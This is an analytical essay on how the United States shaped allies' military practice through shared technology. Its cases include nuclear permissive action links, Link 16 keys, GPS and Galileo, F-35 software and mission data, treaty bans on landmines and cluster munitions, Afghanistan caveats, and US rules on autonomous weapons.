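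Because they followed the Americans twice, the other allies had to buy a second generation of rifles and supply a second calibre alongside 7.62 mm, which remained a NATO standard. Some of that expense would have come anyway, since by 1970 Britain's L1A1 rifle was becoming expensive to produce and hard to maintain. Britain would still have changed calibre in 1980 if it had adopted the .280, because an army alone with its own calibre would have had even more reason to join the others. But it would have had a lighter rifle with less recoil in the meantime.

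### Did the cartridge carry a norm?

Britain meets the preference condition for the cartridge, because it announced the .280 and Churchill gave it up without disputing the technical case for it. It does not clearly meet that condition for the rifle, because the War Office had been willing to take the FN in January 1951, before the Americans rejected the .280. Britain meets the difficulty condition in a weaker form. It could have made the .280 by itself, but it would have had two calibres for years and no allied factory to rely on. The choice clearly affected conduct, since soldiers who might have carried a controllable automatic rifle carried one that fired single shots.

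Britain certainly adopted a design preference for range and power over ease of control, but it is less clear that it adopted a norm. A norm would have to govern what soldiers may or must do, and the 7.62 mm standard contained no such rule. An army that wanted automatic fire could still get it from machine guns. However, a cartridge that makes one way of fighting impractical can have much the same effect as an order, especially once a generation of recruits has trained with it.

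The restriction on automatic fire is the closest thing to a norm in this history. Churchill told the Commons that a private soldier would not be able to switch the new British rifle to automatic himself. An armourer would have to convert it, on orders from above. The rifle's mechanism therefore enforced a rule about who may decide how to use force. But Churchill's own reason for the rule was to stop frightened men from emptying their magazines, and John Strachey, Labour's former war secretary, pointed out that it could apply equally to the EM-2. The American cartridge made the restriction sensible, but a British government might have imposed it anyway, so it is arguable whether Britain adopted any norm along with the cartridge.

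## Locks, keys and software that one partner controls, from the 1960s to the F-35

The British government stopped its soldiers from switching their rifles to automatic, but it could have reversed that decision at any time because the armourers worked for it. An ally has less freedom when the dominant partner controls a component of a shared system. The partner designs the system to work badly, or not at all, without a certain code, key or data file, and decides when to supply it, on what terms and for how long. The ally's officers can still give any order, but they cannot carry out one that needs the missing part.

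### American warheads on allied launchers

In the 1950s the United States wanted its NATO allies to be able to deliver American nuclear weapons in a war, but the Atomic Energy Act did not let it give them the weapons in peacetime. So the ally owned the aircraft or missile, and the United States kept the warhead.

Britain and the United States jointly controlled the Thor missiles in England from 1958 to 1963. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told the Commons that Royal Air Force (RAF) units would operate them, that the warheads would stay in American custody, and that only a "joint positive decision of both Governments" could launch one (Hansard, 1958). At the launch site, an RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government therefore had a veto, which its officer at the site could enforce by withholding a key.

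In continental Europe, allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs already on board. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme, suspected that the United States had custody of these bombs in name only. In February 1960 the committee met officials in closed session amid a dispute over whether to put American nuclear rockets on British interceptors before any fighting began. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* recounts that a New York newspaper carried a well-informed story about the session the next morning, and that President Eisenhower ended up discussing custody in public the same day.

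At the end of that year, members of the committee toured fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries. By one account, which is hazy on details, they found a foreign pilot sitting in an armed aircraft with a lone eighteen-year-old American sentry beside it. They asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

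Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, described it to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the incoming commander of NATO's forces in Europe, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said the United States had, for practical purposes, turned its weapons over to friendly nations, and "it was just a token custody on our part". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a colonels' revolt in a country with an unstable government. He also complained that the executive was evading the law while most of Congress believed it was complying.

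Agnew proposed an electronic lock whose master control Americans would hold. In an early version, a switch inside the weapon blocked the arming circuit until two American custodians plugged in a portable decoder and entered a four-digit number, which could be split so that neither knew all of it. An ally that had the bomb and an aircraft to drop it from could not set off a nuclear explosion without the number. Engineers later named the device a permissive action link (PAL).

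### The order of June 1962

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending further weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962 is the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). Attached to it is a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

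1. stop a single psychotic person from firing a weapon;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably give decisive protection against psychotic individuals and would deter unauthorised use by the forces that held the weapons. They could not achieve the last aim, because someone with enough time might bypass them. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get the coded switch. Some bombs that were hard to convert would get a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, the custodians would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if someone broke in.

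He gave Kennedy five options, each adding to the one before. The costs here are rounded.

| Option | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | $3 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in the UK | $8 million | October 1963 |
| III | British systems based in the UK as well | $10 million | December 1963 |
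| IV | American weapons committed to NATO as well, except on US systems based in the UK | $15 million | March 1964 |
| V | US systems based in the UK and on carriers in European waters as well | $23 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth, so his order also bound American units. Holifield objected that he had wanted a lock against seizure by foreigners and saw no need for one on weapons aboard American ships. Lemnitzer agreed and added that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the numbers for the locks, American troops could not use their weapons. The committee had already found one base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the commander in Paris.

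The underlying argument was about whether allies deserved equal treatment. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted uniform rules. Holifield said they had even taken two-stage weapons away from American alert units because allied units were not allowed them. He thought Congress had meant each ally to be judged separately, and he trusted Britain much more than France, where gunmen had just tried to kill President de Gaulle. Locking everything was more expensive, but it meant Washington did not have to tell Germany or Italy that it trusted them less than its own army.

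The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top government priority in March of that year. Installation still took far longer than Wiesner had scheduled. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, quarrelled in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many of the weapons in the region had no coded locks and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installation took two more years, and in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Designers improved the locks by burying them deep inside the weapon, lengthening the codes to as many as twelve digits, and making some weapons disable themselves after too many wrong attempts.

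A chapter of a US Defense Department manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), describes how the rule works inside an allied force. NATO commanders send the allied unit its mission, and American commanders separately order the American custodians at the same base to transfer and release the weapon. The custodians hand it over only after valid orders arrive through both channels. The allied crew can refuse to fly the mission but cannot start it unless the Americans release the weapon.

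How far a lock enforces the rule depends on who has the code. Wiesner pointed out that a headquarters at any level could keep it, and that in an emergency the American custodian in the field could have it, which would restore the earlier arrangement. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes for its missile silos in the United States to eight zeros, which would have made those locks ineffective. The Air Force has denied that it did so.

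Allied governments had already agreed on paper that they needed an American release before using the weapons, so the locks mostly turned a promise into a physical barrier. The governments may not have wanted anything different, but the commanders of 1974 evidently did, and the locks made a difference to them once fitted. The Italian government wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, which an American code could not provide. Italy could keep its own pilots on the ground, but the lock gave it no way to stop an American pilot.

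Lemnitzer expected this kind of control to weaken. He told the committee that the United States also had a complete veto over whether an ally could buy the missiles to carry the warheads, but that an ally might one day go to the British or the French for a nuclear capability. The locks on American warheads would not constrain an ally that could use other weapons instead.

### Why Britain had no such locks

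Britain had an alternative to American warheads because it built its own. Its WE 177 bomb entered service in 1966, and it had 270 of them by 1977 (Walker 2019, *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*). The bombs were normally at the disposal of NATO commanders, but Britain reserved the right to take them back for its own use. Crews armed them with a key in a simple lock like those on bicycles until the RAF gave up the last of them in 1998, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*. British forces in NATO therefore worked under American locks only when they used American warheads.

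All of Britain's nuclear weapons are now on submarines. In *United Kingdom* (2019), Rear Admiral John Gower, a former head of nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains that their missiles have no permissive action links, physical or electronic, because an attack could destroy the government and leave nobody to transmit a code. Each prime minister writes the submarine commanders a letter that they may open only in that case, and it may order them to fire. There would be little point in fitting a lock and keeping the code on board, because the commander could open it himself.

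The American locks exist to prevent anyone from firing without the president's approval. The British arrangement gives more weight to ensuring that an enemy cannot escape retaliation by killing the prime minister. Circumstances partly explain the difference, since the US Navy also did without such locks at sea for decades. The RAF's bombs are better evidence that Britain preferred a different approach, because they were kept on land, where locks would have been practical. The British government has not always been so open about this. When Lord Kennet asked whether the Trident missiles that Britain buys from the United States would come with coded locks, the minister would say only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995).

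Britain's Trident force is independent in the sense that Washington cannot stop a launch. The missile steers by inertial guidance and the stars and does not need the American GPS satellites. But Britain relies on the United States for upkeep. Gower writes that it has title to 58 missiles in a common pool in Georgia, where they return for servicing. If the United States ended that access, the missiles already at sea would still work, but over the following years Britain would run short of serviceable ones.

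In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters to carry American B61-12 bombs for NATO. The historian James Jinks writes in *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* (2026) that the bombs stay in American custody until the president releases them. The RAF is therefore to return to a nuclear role under an American rule that it avoided when it had its own bomb, the WE 177. Ministers began looking for a British successor to that bomb in 1976 and cancelled the effort in 1993. Britain has retired the WE 177, and Jinks thinks a new bomb is probably still unaffordable, which leaves Britain without an inexpensive way to refuse the American rule.

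### Keys that expire every day

An ally would open a nuclear lock at most once, but it must constantly replace the encryption keys for its tactical radio networks and aircraft identification. The United States plays a large part in producing and managing these keys.

Access to Link 16, the NATO data link, requires a secret key. A terminal jumps between 51 radio frequencies thousands of times a second in a pattern that depends on the key, and it also encrypts each message. An aircraft without the current key receives only noise. Crews normally load the keys for today and tomorrow. The US National Security Agency (NSA) approves the encryption and controls the supply of American keys, so an ally that lost access to them would drop off the network within about two days. It would still have its aircraft, radars and voice radios, but its pilots would no longer see the information shared over the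 network.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems work on a similar principle. A radar sends an encrypted question, and a transponder with the right key sends back a valid answer. A missing answer removes one of the main reasons not to shoot, though it does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew. The British inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. Nobody had withheld a key, but the incident shows how much an ally's aircrew depend on being able to answer.

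In the early 2000s the NSA judged Mode 4, the older IFF mode, to be out of date, and around 2020 the United States and NATO replaced it with Mode 5. Allies also had to buy new equipment, on a timetable that followed from an American security judgement. This is a weak example of a shared standard carrying a norm, because the timetable was probably sensible and most allies would have wanted secure IFF anyway.

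India is a clearer case, although it is a US partner, not a treaty ally. The United States supplies its best encrypted radios only to states that sign an agreement to protect them, which can allow for American inspections. India disliked the terms and for years flew American transport and patrol aircraft with commercial radios instead. These substitutes were good enough for flying alone but much less useful for working with the US Navy. In 2018 India signed a version of the agreement written for it.

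### Satellite navigation

The United States designed the Global Positioning System (GPS) with two levels of service. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, mainly by slightly altering the timing of the satellites' clocks, so that an ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. Military receivers with American keys could remove the error, but allied forces could get them only by agreement with Washington.

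The rule proved hard to maintain. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces did not have enough military receivers, so they bought civilian ones and switched the blurring off. Engineers also found a way around the blurring. A station at a precisely surveyed point can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the difference, which nearby receivers then subtract. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government was adding. President Clinton ended the blurring on 1 May 2000, and the Pentagon later decided to leave the feature out of its next generation of satellites. The United States kept the ability to jam the civilian signal in a particular region.

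European governments were still unhappy about relying on a system run by a foreign military, and in 2002 the EU went ahead with its own, Galileo. It was to include an encrypted service for governments, with European keys. But the planned Galileo signals overlapped with the M-code, a new military signal the Americans were preparing. In a war, the United States wanted to be able to jam every other navigation signal over the battlefield while its own forces kept using the M-code. If Galileo used the same part of the spectrum, jamming it would jam the M-code too. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had warned European defence ministers of this in a letter in December 2001.

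The two sides settled the matter in June 2004. The EU changed the design of its signals to keep them clear of the M-code, and both sides agreed to use a common design for their open civilian signals so that one cheap receiver could use both systems. Europe got its own satellites and keys, and the United States got the clause it cared about most, which amounts to a norm that American forces must be able to jam an ally's navigation system without jamming their own. The Europeans would have chosen differently, which meets the preference condition, and the change is built into the satellites, which meets the difficulty condition. Its effect on conduct will appear only if somebody jams Galileo in a war.

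Allies other than the United States also control keys. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission excluded it from the secure parts of Galileo, which British companies had helped to build. In 2018 Theresa May's government gave up on using the encrypted service for its armed forces and chose to rely on GPS instead.

### The F-35's source code and data

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and many allies. Much of what it can do depends on software. To alter that software properly, allies need the source code, the form in which programmers write it, which the United States has not shared with them.

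Britain, the largest foreign investor in the aircraft's development, tried to change that. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade it independently. In May President Bush and Tony Blair issued a joint statement promising Britain "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed the next stage of the programme that December. But in 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code and that American staff would make the changes and send out the upgrades. By then Britain was planning aircraft carriers around the F-35, and its bargaining position was weaker than in 2006.

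The mission data files matter more from day to day. When the aircraft detects a radar signal, its computer compares it with known signals in the files to tell the pilot what it is and how to avoid it. The files differ by region and go out of date as opponents move their radars or change how they transmit. An aircraft with old files still flies and fights, but it may label a new missile battery as unknown. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida write the files. Australia, Canada and Britain have shared one laboratory there, and Norway and Italy another. Their staff therefore have a say in what the aircraft looks for, but they work on an American base with American tools.

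The aircraft also needs a logistics network that tracks parts, plans maintenance and passes on data. ODIN is now replacing the original network, ALIS. Partners complained that ALIS sent too much about their operations to the United States, and the programme paid for a filter that lets them hold some of it back. American officials said in 2016 that an F-35 could go about thirty days without a connection.

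Israel got better terms. Its version, the F-35I, runs an Israeli command and communications system on top of the American software and carries Israeli weapons and electronic warfare equipment. Israel can also do heavy maintenance at home. As far as is publicly known, it does not have the source code. Israel's electronics industry could build the additions, and the US government was willing to let Israel use them. Britain also has a strong electronics industry, so industrial skill alone does not explain the difference.

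### Switching off and ceasing to support

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week, and Europeans began asking what it could do to their F-35s. A spokesman for the German radar maker Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour. He offered no evidence, and added that it would be easier to ground the aircraft through the mission planning system. The F-35 programme office replied on 18 March, "There is no kill switch." The Belgian and Swiss defence authorities also dismissed the idea.

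A kill switch here means a command that would disable an aircraft already in an ally's hands. There is no public evidence that the F-35 has one. The denials are not conclusive, because the partners cannot read the source code and must largely trust what they are told about it. But an enemy who found a hidden switch could exploit it, and its discovery would do lasting damage to American arms exports. Those are good reasons not to build one, especially when the supplier has a simpler method available.

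That method is to withhold file updates and parts, which gradually makes the aircraft less useful without any hidden code or hostile signal. The dependence it relies on is well documented. Ukraine seems to have experienced this to some extent. During the pause, press reports said that the Americans had stopped updating the jamming equipment on its F-16s, which kept flying with settings that would become less effective as Russian radars changed.

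The sooner a component expires, the sooner an ally is affected when its supplier withholds a replacement. An ally would notice a missing Link 16 key within days and a missing mission data file perhaps within weeks or months, if the opponent was adapting. A supplier that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a customer at once. Older equipment could last much longer without support. Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which Washington cut off all support. Iranian crews still flew them through eight years of war with Iraq, using smuggled and home-made parts and stripping some aircraft to keep others flying. An F-35 would be harder to keep flying this way because no workshop can improvise the software.

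Withdrawing access to a weapon may not change what a state does, even when the loss is painful. When Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, the United States warned that Turkey could not have both the S-400 and the F-35, because the S-400's radars might collect data on the aircraft. Turkey took delivery of the missiles in July 2019, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme within days. This enforced the American rule about who may have an F-35, but it did not get Turkey to give up the S-400.

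The F-35 programme has had a more definite effect on Britain's rules for arms exports. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war. It exempted F-35 parts, unless they were going directly to Israel. British factories make parts for every F-35, and these parts go into a global pool that all operators use. Ministers said they could not keep the parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet and damaging NATO's security. In June 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge to the exemption.

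This case meets all three conditions for concluding that a norm has travelled. Britain's own criteria pointed to suspension, and it did suspend comparable licences. But because of the shared supply system, applying the same criteria to the F-35 would have had serious consequences, so the parts kept flowing without any American official having to withhold anything. By contrast, a Dutch appeals court ordered its government in February 2024 to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel from a regional warehouse in the Netherlands. The government obeyed while it appealed, but the United States could still supply Israel from stocks elsewhere.

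## How allies with different rules have operated together, from landmines to Afghanistan

Britain made an exception to its export rules for the shared F-35 fleet, but allies have kept their own rules more successfully when each brought its own weapons. Most NATO armies have fought beside American forces while observing weapons bans that the United States rejects. In Afghanistan, dozens of national contingents served under one commander while following restrictions set by their own governments.

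### The landmine ban and the meaning of "assist"

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Most NATO states joined, but the United States did not. Article 1 forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. The ban on assistance was awkward for NATO, whose largest army still had the mines. A Canadian officer in a joint headquarters, for instance, might help plan an advance protected by American mines.

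The members had not agreed on what counted as assisting and worked it out mainly through national declarations. By 2004, 32 states had declared that they would take no part in planning or carrying out mine use in joint operations (Landmine Monitor, *Joint Military Operations (Article 1)*, 2004). By 2009, the number had risen to 43 (Landmine Monitor, *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)*, 2009). Many members also agreed that "mere participation" in an operation with a non-member was lawful.

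Canada's chief of defence staff gave his forces unusually precise instructions in 1998, before the treaty took effect. Canadians could join operations with a non-member but could not lay mines or ask others to, even indirectly. Canada would not agree to rules of engagement or plans that let the combined force use mines, although a non-member could use them for its own national purposes. Canadian staff officers could work on a multinational plan but not on any planning for mines. A combined force under Canadian command would not use mines. Canadians under foreign command who took part in using them would face prosecution at home.

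Other states drew the line in different places:

| Question | Stricter answer | Looser answer |
|---|---|---|
| May our troops benefit from a minefield that another state has laid? | Portugal, UK | Australia, New Zealand, Norway |
| May our troops protect foreign soldiers while they lay mines? | New Zealand | Australia |
| May American mines stay in storage on our soil? | Italy, Norway and Spain had them removed | Germany, Japan, Qatar and the UK declared them outside national jurisdiction or control |

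Some states gave looser answers because they depended on a larger partner. New Zealand explained that a small country "heavily reliant on interoperability" could not avoid the cover of a minefield while its troops were under foreign command. Britain's answer was stricter, but the Ministry of Defence added that any interpretation would take account of military realities on the battlefield. Britain also appeared both among the states that prohibited foreign mines on their territory and among those that declared American stocks outside their jurisdiction.

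In 2004 the chairs of a treaty committee proposed a common list of forbidden acts. Germany saw no merit in "defining behavior which it knows it cannot live up to", because its agreements with allied forces stationed in Germany limited its jurisdiction and it might have to help protect their storage sites. Japan objected that states in different circumstances could not share one treaty without some abstraction.

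The ban therefore worked better on members' own soldiers than on land they had made available to the Americans. Landmines were also a fairly easy test, because few allied commanders thought they needed them.

### Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians long afterwards. In 2004 the US Defense Department told Congress that cluster shells and rockets made up over 80 percent of the Army's fire support capability.

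When Norway and other states began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, the United States stayed out of the talks but lobbied allies who took part. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a paper that American embassies gave to officials in NATO countries late that year. In it, the US government called the landmine treaty's effects on NATO "tolerable only because Allies do not consider anti-personnel mines central" to their defence. It considered cluster munitions "more mission critical" and warned that a similar ban on assistance would disrupt combined planning, training, procurement and logistics.

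Australia called the issue a "red line". Military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain feared that their personnel could be prosecuted over weapons that Americans had fired. Norway, a NATO member, thought the problem was manageable. Its lawyers pointed out that allies already fought together under different laws, since the United States had joined neither the landmine treaty nor Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets rules for protecting civilians in war. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, the issue was almost the last one negotiators settled in Dublin in May 2008.

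The convention allows no reservations, so members could not exempt themselves one at a time, as they can with a NATO standard. The negotiators had to put the exemption into the common text. Article 21, as published by the United Nations, has four paragraphs:

1. Members must encourage other states to join.
2. Members must notify the governments of non-members of their obligations, promote the convention's norms, and make their "best efforts to discourage" non-members from using cluster munitions.
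3. "Notwithstanding" Article 1, which contains the convention's prohibitions, members and their soldiers may engage in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might do things a member may not.
4. Paragraph 3 does not authorise a member to develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, to stockpile or transfer them itself, to use them itself, or to expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

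Article 1 also forbids members to assist others, but paragraph 4 does not mention assistance, and its last clause is narrow. If a British patrol under fire calls for help from an American artillery battery, and the battery decides to fire cluster shells, the patrol has not broken paragraph 4. Read literally, the paragraph would not even stop the patrol from asking for cluster shells by name, because the final choice belongs to the battery.

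After the text of the cluster munitions treaty was finished, and shortly before the signing ceremony in December 2008, the U.S. State Department (2008) asked its embassies to find out how host governments read Article 21. It was concerned about storing cluster munitions in member states, moving them across members' territory and conducting combined operations. In another cable, it warned that a narrow reading could have consequences for future NATO operations. Afghanistan signed even though its president, Hamid Karzai, had given Washington "assurances to the contrary", as the Arms Control Association reports from cables that WikiLeaks published. Later that month, the United States told Kabul that it read the article as covering all preparations for future operations, as well as the transit, storage and use of cluster munitions on a member's territory.

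Most states that took a position did not accept so broad a reading. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counted at least 17 members and signatories, including Norway, that thought the ban on assistance still applied in joint operations, and eight whose views were ambiguous. Australia, Canada and the UK disagreed with the 17. Australia's defence department said its personnel could help plan an operation that might involve a cluster attack, and could provide intelligence and logistical support for it. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiating team, resigned in 2011 because he thought the government's draft law would let Canada "aid and abet" the use of the weapon.

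The Cluster Munition Coalition, which had campaigned for the ban, argues that the convention cannot sensibly require members to discourage the use of these weapons and also let them help others use them. Ireland similarly said that deliberate help is inconsistent with the "best efforts" in paragraph 2. This is a good argument from the convention's purpose, but the wording supports it less. "Notwithstanding" suggests that paragraph 3 takes priority over Article 1, and Dutch ministers told their parliament that it does, within the limits of paragraph 4. The ministers still planned to urge partners not to use the weapon, and to enter national caveats wherever the rules of engagement allowed it. Article 21 gives governments room to assist without obliging them to.

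Better evidence for the critics is that some governments have used Article 21, a clause about joint operations, as a reason not to condemn cluster munitions outright. In 2015 the members issued a declaration condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor". According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Australia, Canada, Lithuania and the UK objected that such an absolute condemnation was incompatible with Article 21.

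German law forbids moving cluster munitions into, out of or through the country. In July 2024 a German broadcaster reported that a US Army spokesperson had confirmed that American cluster shells were shipped from a US base at Miesau through Germany and Poland to Ukraine. German officials said they could not confirm it. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2024), the coalition said its researchers had therefore removed Germany from their list of states that regard transit and foreign stockpiles as prohibited.

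The ban on members' own use has held up much better. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member since it joined, and 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks. American pressure affected the treaty's text and some allies' laws on assistance, but it did not lead those allies to rearm with cluster shells. It is harder to say how far the text departed from what the allies wanted. Britain and Australia might have sought a similar clause without American lobbying, to protect their own soldiers from prosecution.

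### Caveats and red cards in Afghanistan

The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan had 37 national contingents and 32,000 troops in late 2006, according to OODA Loop's *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan*. *Comparing Caveats*, by the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald, draws on about 85 interviews with officials and officers to explain how the contingents limited what they would do. Each contingent designated an officer to hold its "red card". If headquarters assigned the contingent an operation its government did not accept, such as a strike on a particular target, that officer told the multinational commanders that his country would not take part.

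The officer's instructions could be as simple as staying out of a certain area or not firing unless fired upon. Some governments let their senior officer on the ground decide, but quite often he had to call home for permission, which took time and could cause controversy both at home and on the ground. If he used the red card, another country's troops could still carry out the operation.

Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known restrictions at 50 to 80, based on remarks by two NATO generals in 2006 and 2008. One country could have several, and the figure leaves out unwritten restrictions, which a commander might discover only when he needed the troops. Some units restricted themselves to avoid a political row at home, and officers called these limits "soft caveats". More than one senior commander described unstated caveats as "insidious".

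Commanders also complained about written caveats. General John Craddock, a former NATO supreme commander, said that caveats "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan" and damaged unity of command. Some soldiers called restricted contingents "rations-consumers". Saideman and Auerswald conclude that caveats and troop shortages together eased pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. Much of the burden of these refusals therefore fell on allies that had not refused.

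NATO governments discussed reducing caveats at several summits, but the restrictions varied mainly with each country's politics. Coalition governments tended to impose more restrictions because reluctant parties could demand conditions before agreeing to send troops. In countries where one leader decided, much depended on that leader's past experience. Germany's restrictions were notoriously tight in 2009, while Canada had gone from fairly tight rules to flexible ones. Since these allies shared a body of standards, the case supports the objection that shared interfaces leave each ally free to decide how its own forces behave.

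### When the threat changed

Allies kept the weapons bans through two decades of joint operations with the Americans, and some gave them up as their fear of Russia grew. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention, the first by any member, took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also left the Ottawa Convention, and Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the Ottawa Convention for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland is moving to restart domestic landmine production.

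*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) study of the Finnish case, gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, so American politics may have had some influence, but there is no sign that a shared weapon or standard forced the change.

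The treaties' exit rules gave these governments a reason to hurry. Under the cluster munitions convention, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is at war by then, it remains bound until the war ends. The Ottawa Convention has a similar rule, so a government that expects an invasion has to withdraw while it is still at peace.

Fear of an enemy does not always make states leave the Ottawa Convention. Lebanon joined in May 2026 while conflict still affected the country, as FSD's *Are landmines illegal* notes. Norway, which also borders Russia, was not among the five states that left.

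The withdrawals have created a new problem for Finland and Sweden, whose armed forces work closely together. Sweden has interpreted the Ottawa Convention strictly. In 2004 it stated that its personnel on international missions could be involved with anti-personnel mines only to find and clear them, and that nobody could move mines across Swedish territory in violation of the convention. If Sweden keeps to that position, Finland could not bring mines in through Sweden during a war. FOI expects the allies to need solutions quickly.

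### What made refusal workable

Allies could refuse partly because they had separate equipment. Canadian troops who would not lay mines still had their own vehicles and guns, and the Americans still had their mines. Refusal worked less well where the allies' property was mixed, as with the American shells stored in Germany.

The allies also usually had time to apply their own rules. An army can plan a minefield hours or days ahead, so a Canadian staff officer could step out of the planning. In Afghanistan, a red-card holder could often call his capital.

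An identifiable person was also responsible for each refusal. A designated officer held the red card, and Canadian soldiers knew that they would personally face prosecution if they helped to lay mines. Because landmines are easy to recognise, the soldiers could also tell what they were refusing.

Shared software preserves some of the conditions that let allies with different rules operate together. If several allies use one targeting platform but keep their own launchers, a national officer can still decline to fire, but staying out of the preparation is much harder. If a Dutch analyst corrects the label on a vehicle and another ally then strikes it under rules that the Dutch reject, the Netherlands has contributed to the strike without being asked. The allies could prevent this by separating each country's data, but they would lose some of the benefit of sharing a platform.

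The time available to refuse depends on the task. An officer reviewing tomorrow's planned strikes can consult a lawyer, but he may not have time to if the software sends him a hundred recommendations an hour. In engagements too fast for a person to intervene, a government would have to decide beforehand whether to refuse.

The identifiable decision-maker is the condition most likely to disappear unnoticed. Allies can give each country's officer a "red card", the right to reject a target on the platform, but some important choices are made earlier, such as how confident the software must be before it marks a vehicle as hostile. If the supplier's engineers set that level, or change it in an update, the officer is never asked to approve it.

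Software would also make it harder for allies to keep their rules vague. Britain left room for battlefield realities, Japan defended abstract rules, and many contingents in Afghanistan never wrote their limits down. A platform can enforce a national caveat only if somebody enters it as a definite rule. Commanders who complained about unstated caveats might welcome that. But if the parties in a coalition government agreed to a mission only because its limits were vague, they would have to settle those limits before their troops could use the system.

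## From US military AI principles to NATO's, 2012 to 2024

The United States began regulating autonomous weapons in 2012 and adopted five principles for military AI twenty months before all the NATO allies accepted six similar ones in 2021. US officials wanted allies to follow, so the case is a good test of whether a norm passed from the dominant partner to the others. NATO's principles are vague, and vague limits had made it easier for some governments to send troops to Afghanistan.

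### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, its policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The original text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

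The directive relies mainly on approvals by three senior officials, who must agree before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins and again before any unit receives it. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the test plans are sound. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or request new instructions. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive every requirement except the legal review.

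Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Under the 2012 text, these defensive weapons were not allowed to select people as targets. Jammers and other non-lethal weapons are also exempt if the military uses them only against equipment.

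The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the two rounds of approval and the phrase about human judgment. It extended the defensive exemption to weapons that protect drones on operations, and limited the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A weapon whose algorithms or intended targets have changed substantially now needs a new review. Any AI in a weapon must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles, which did not exist in 2012.

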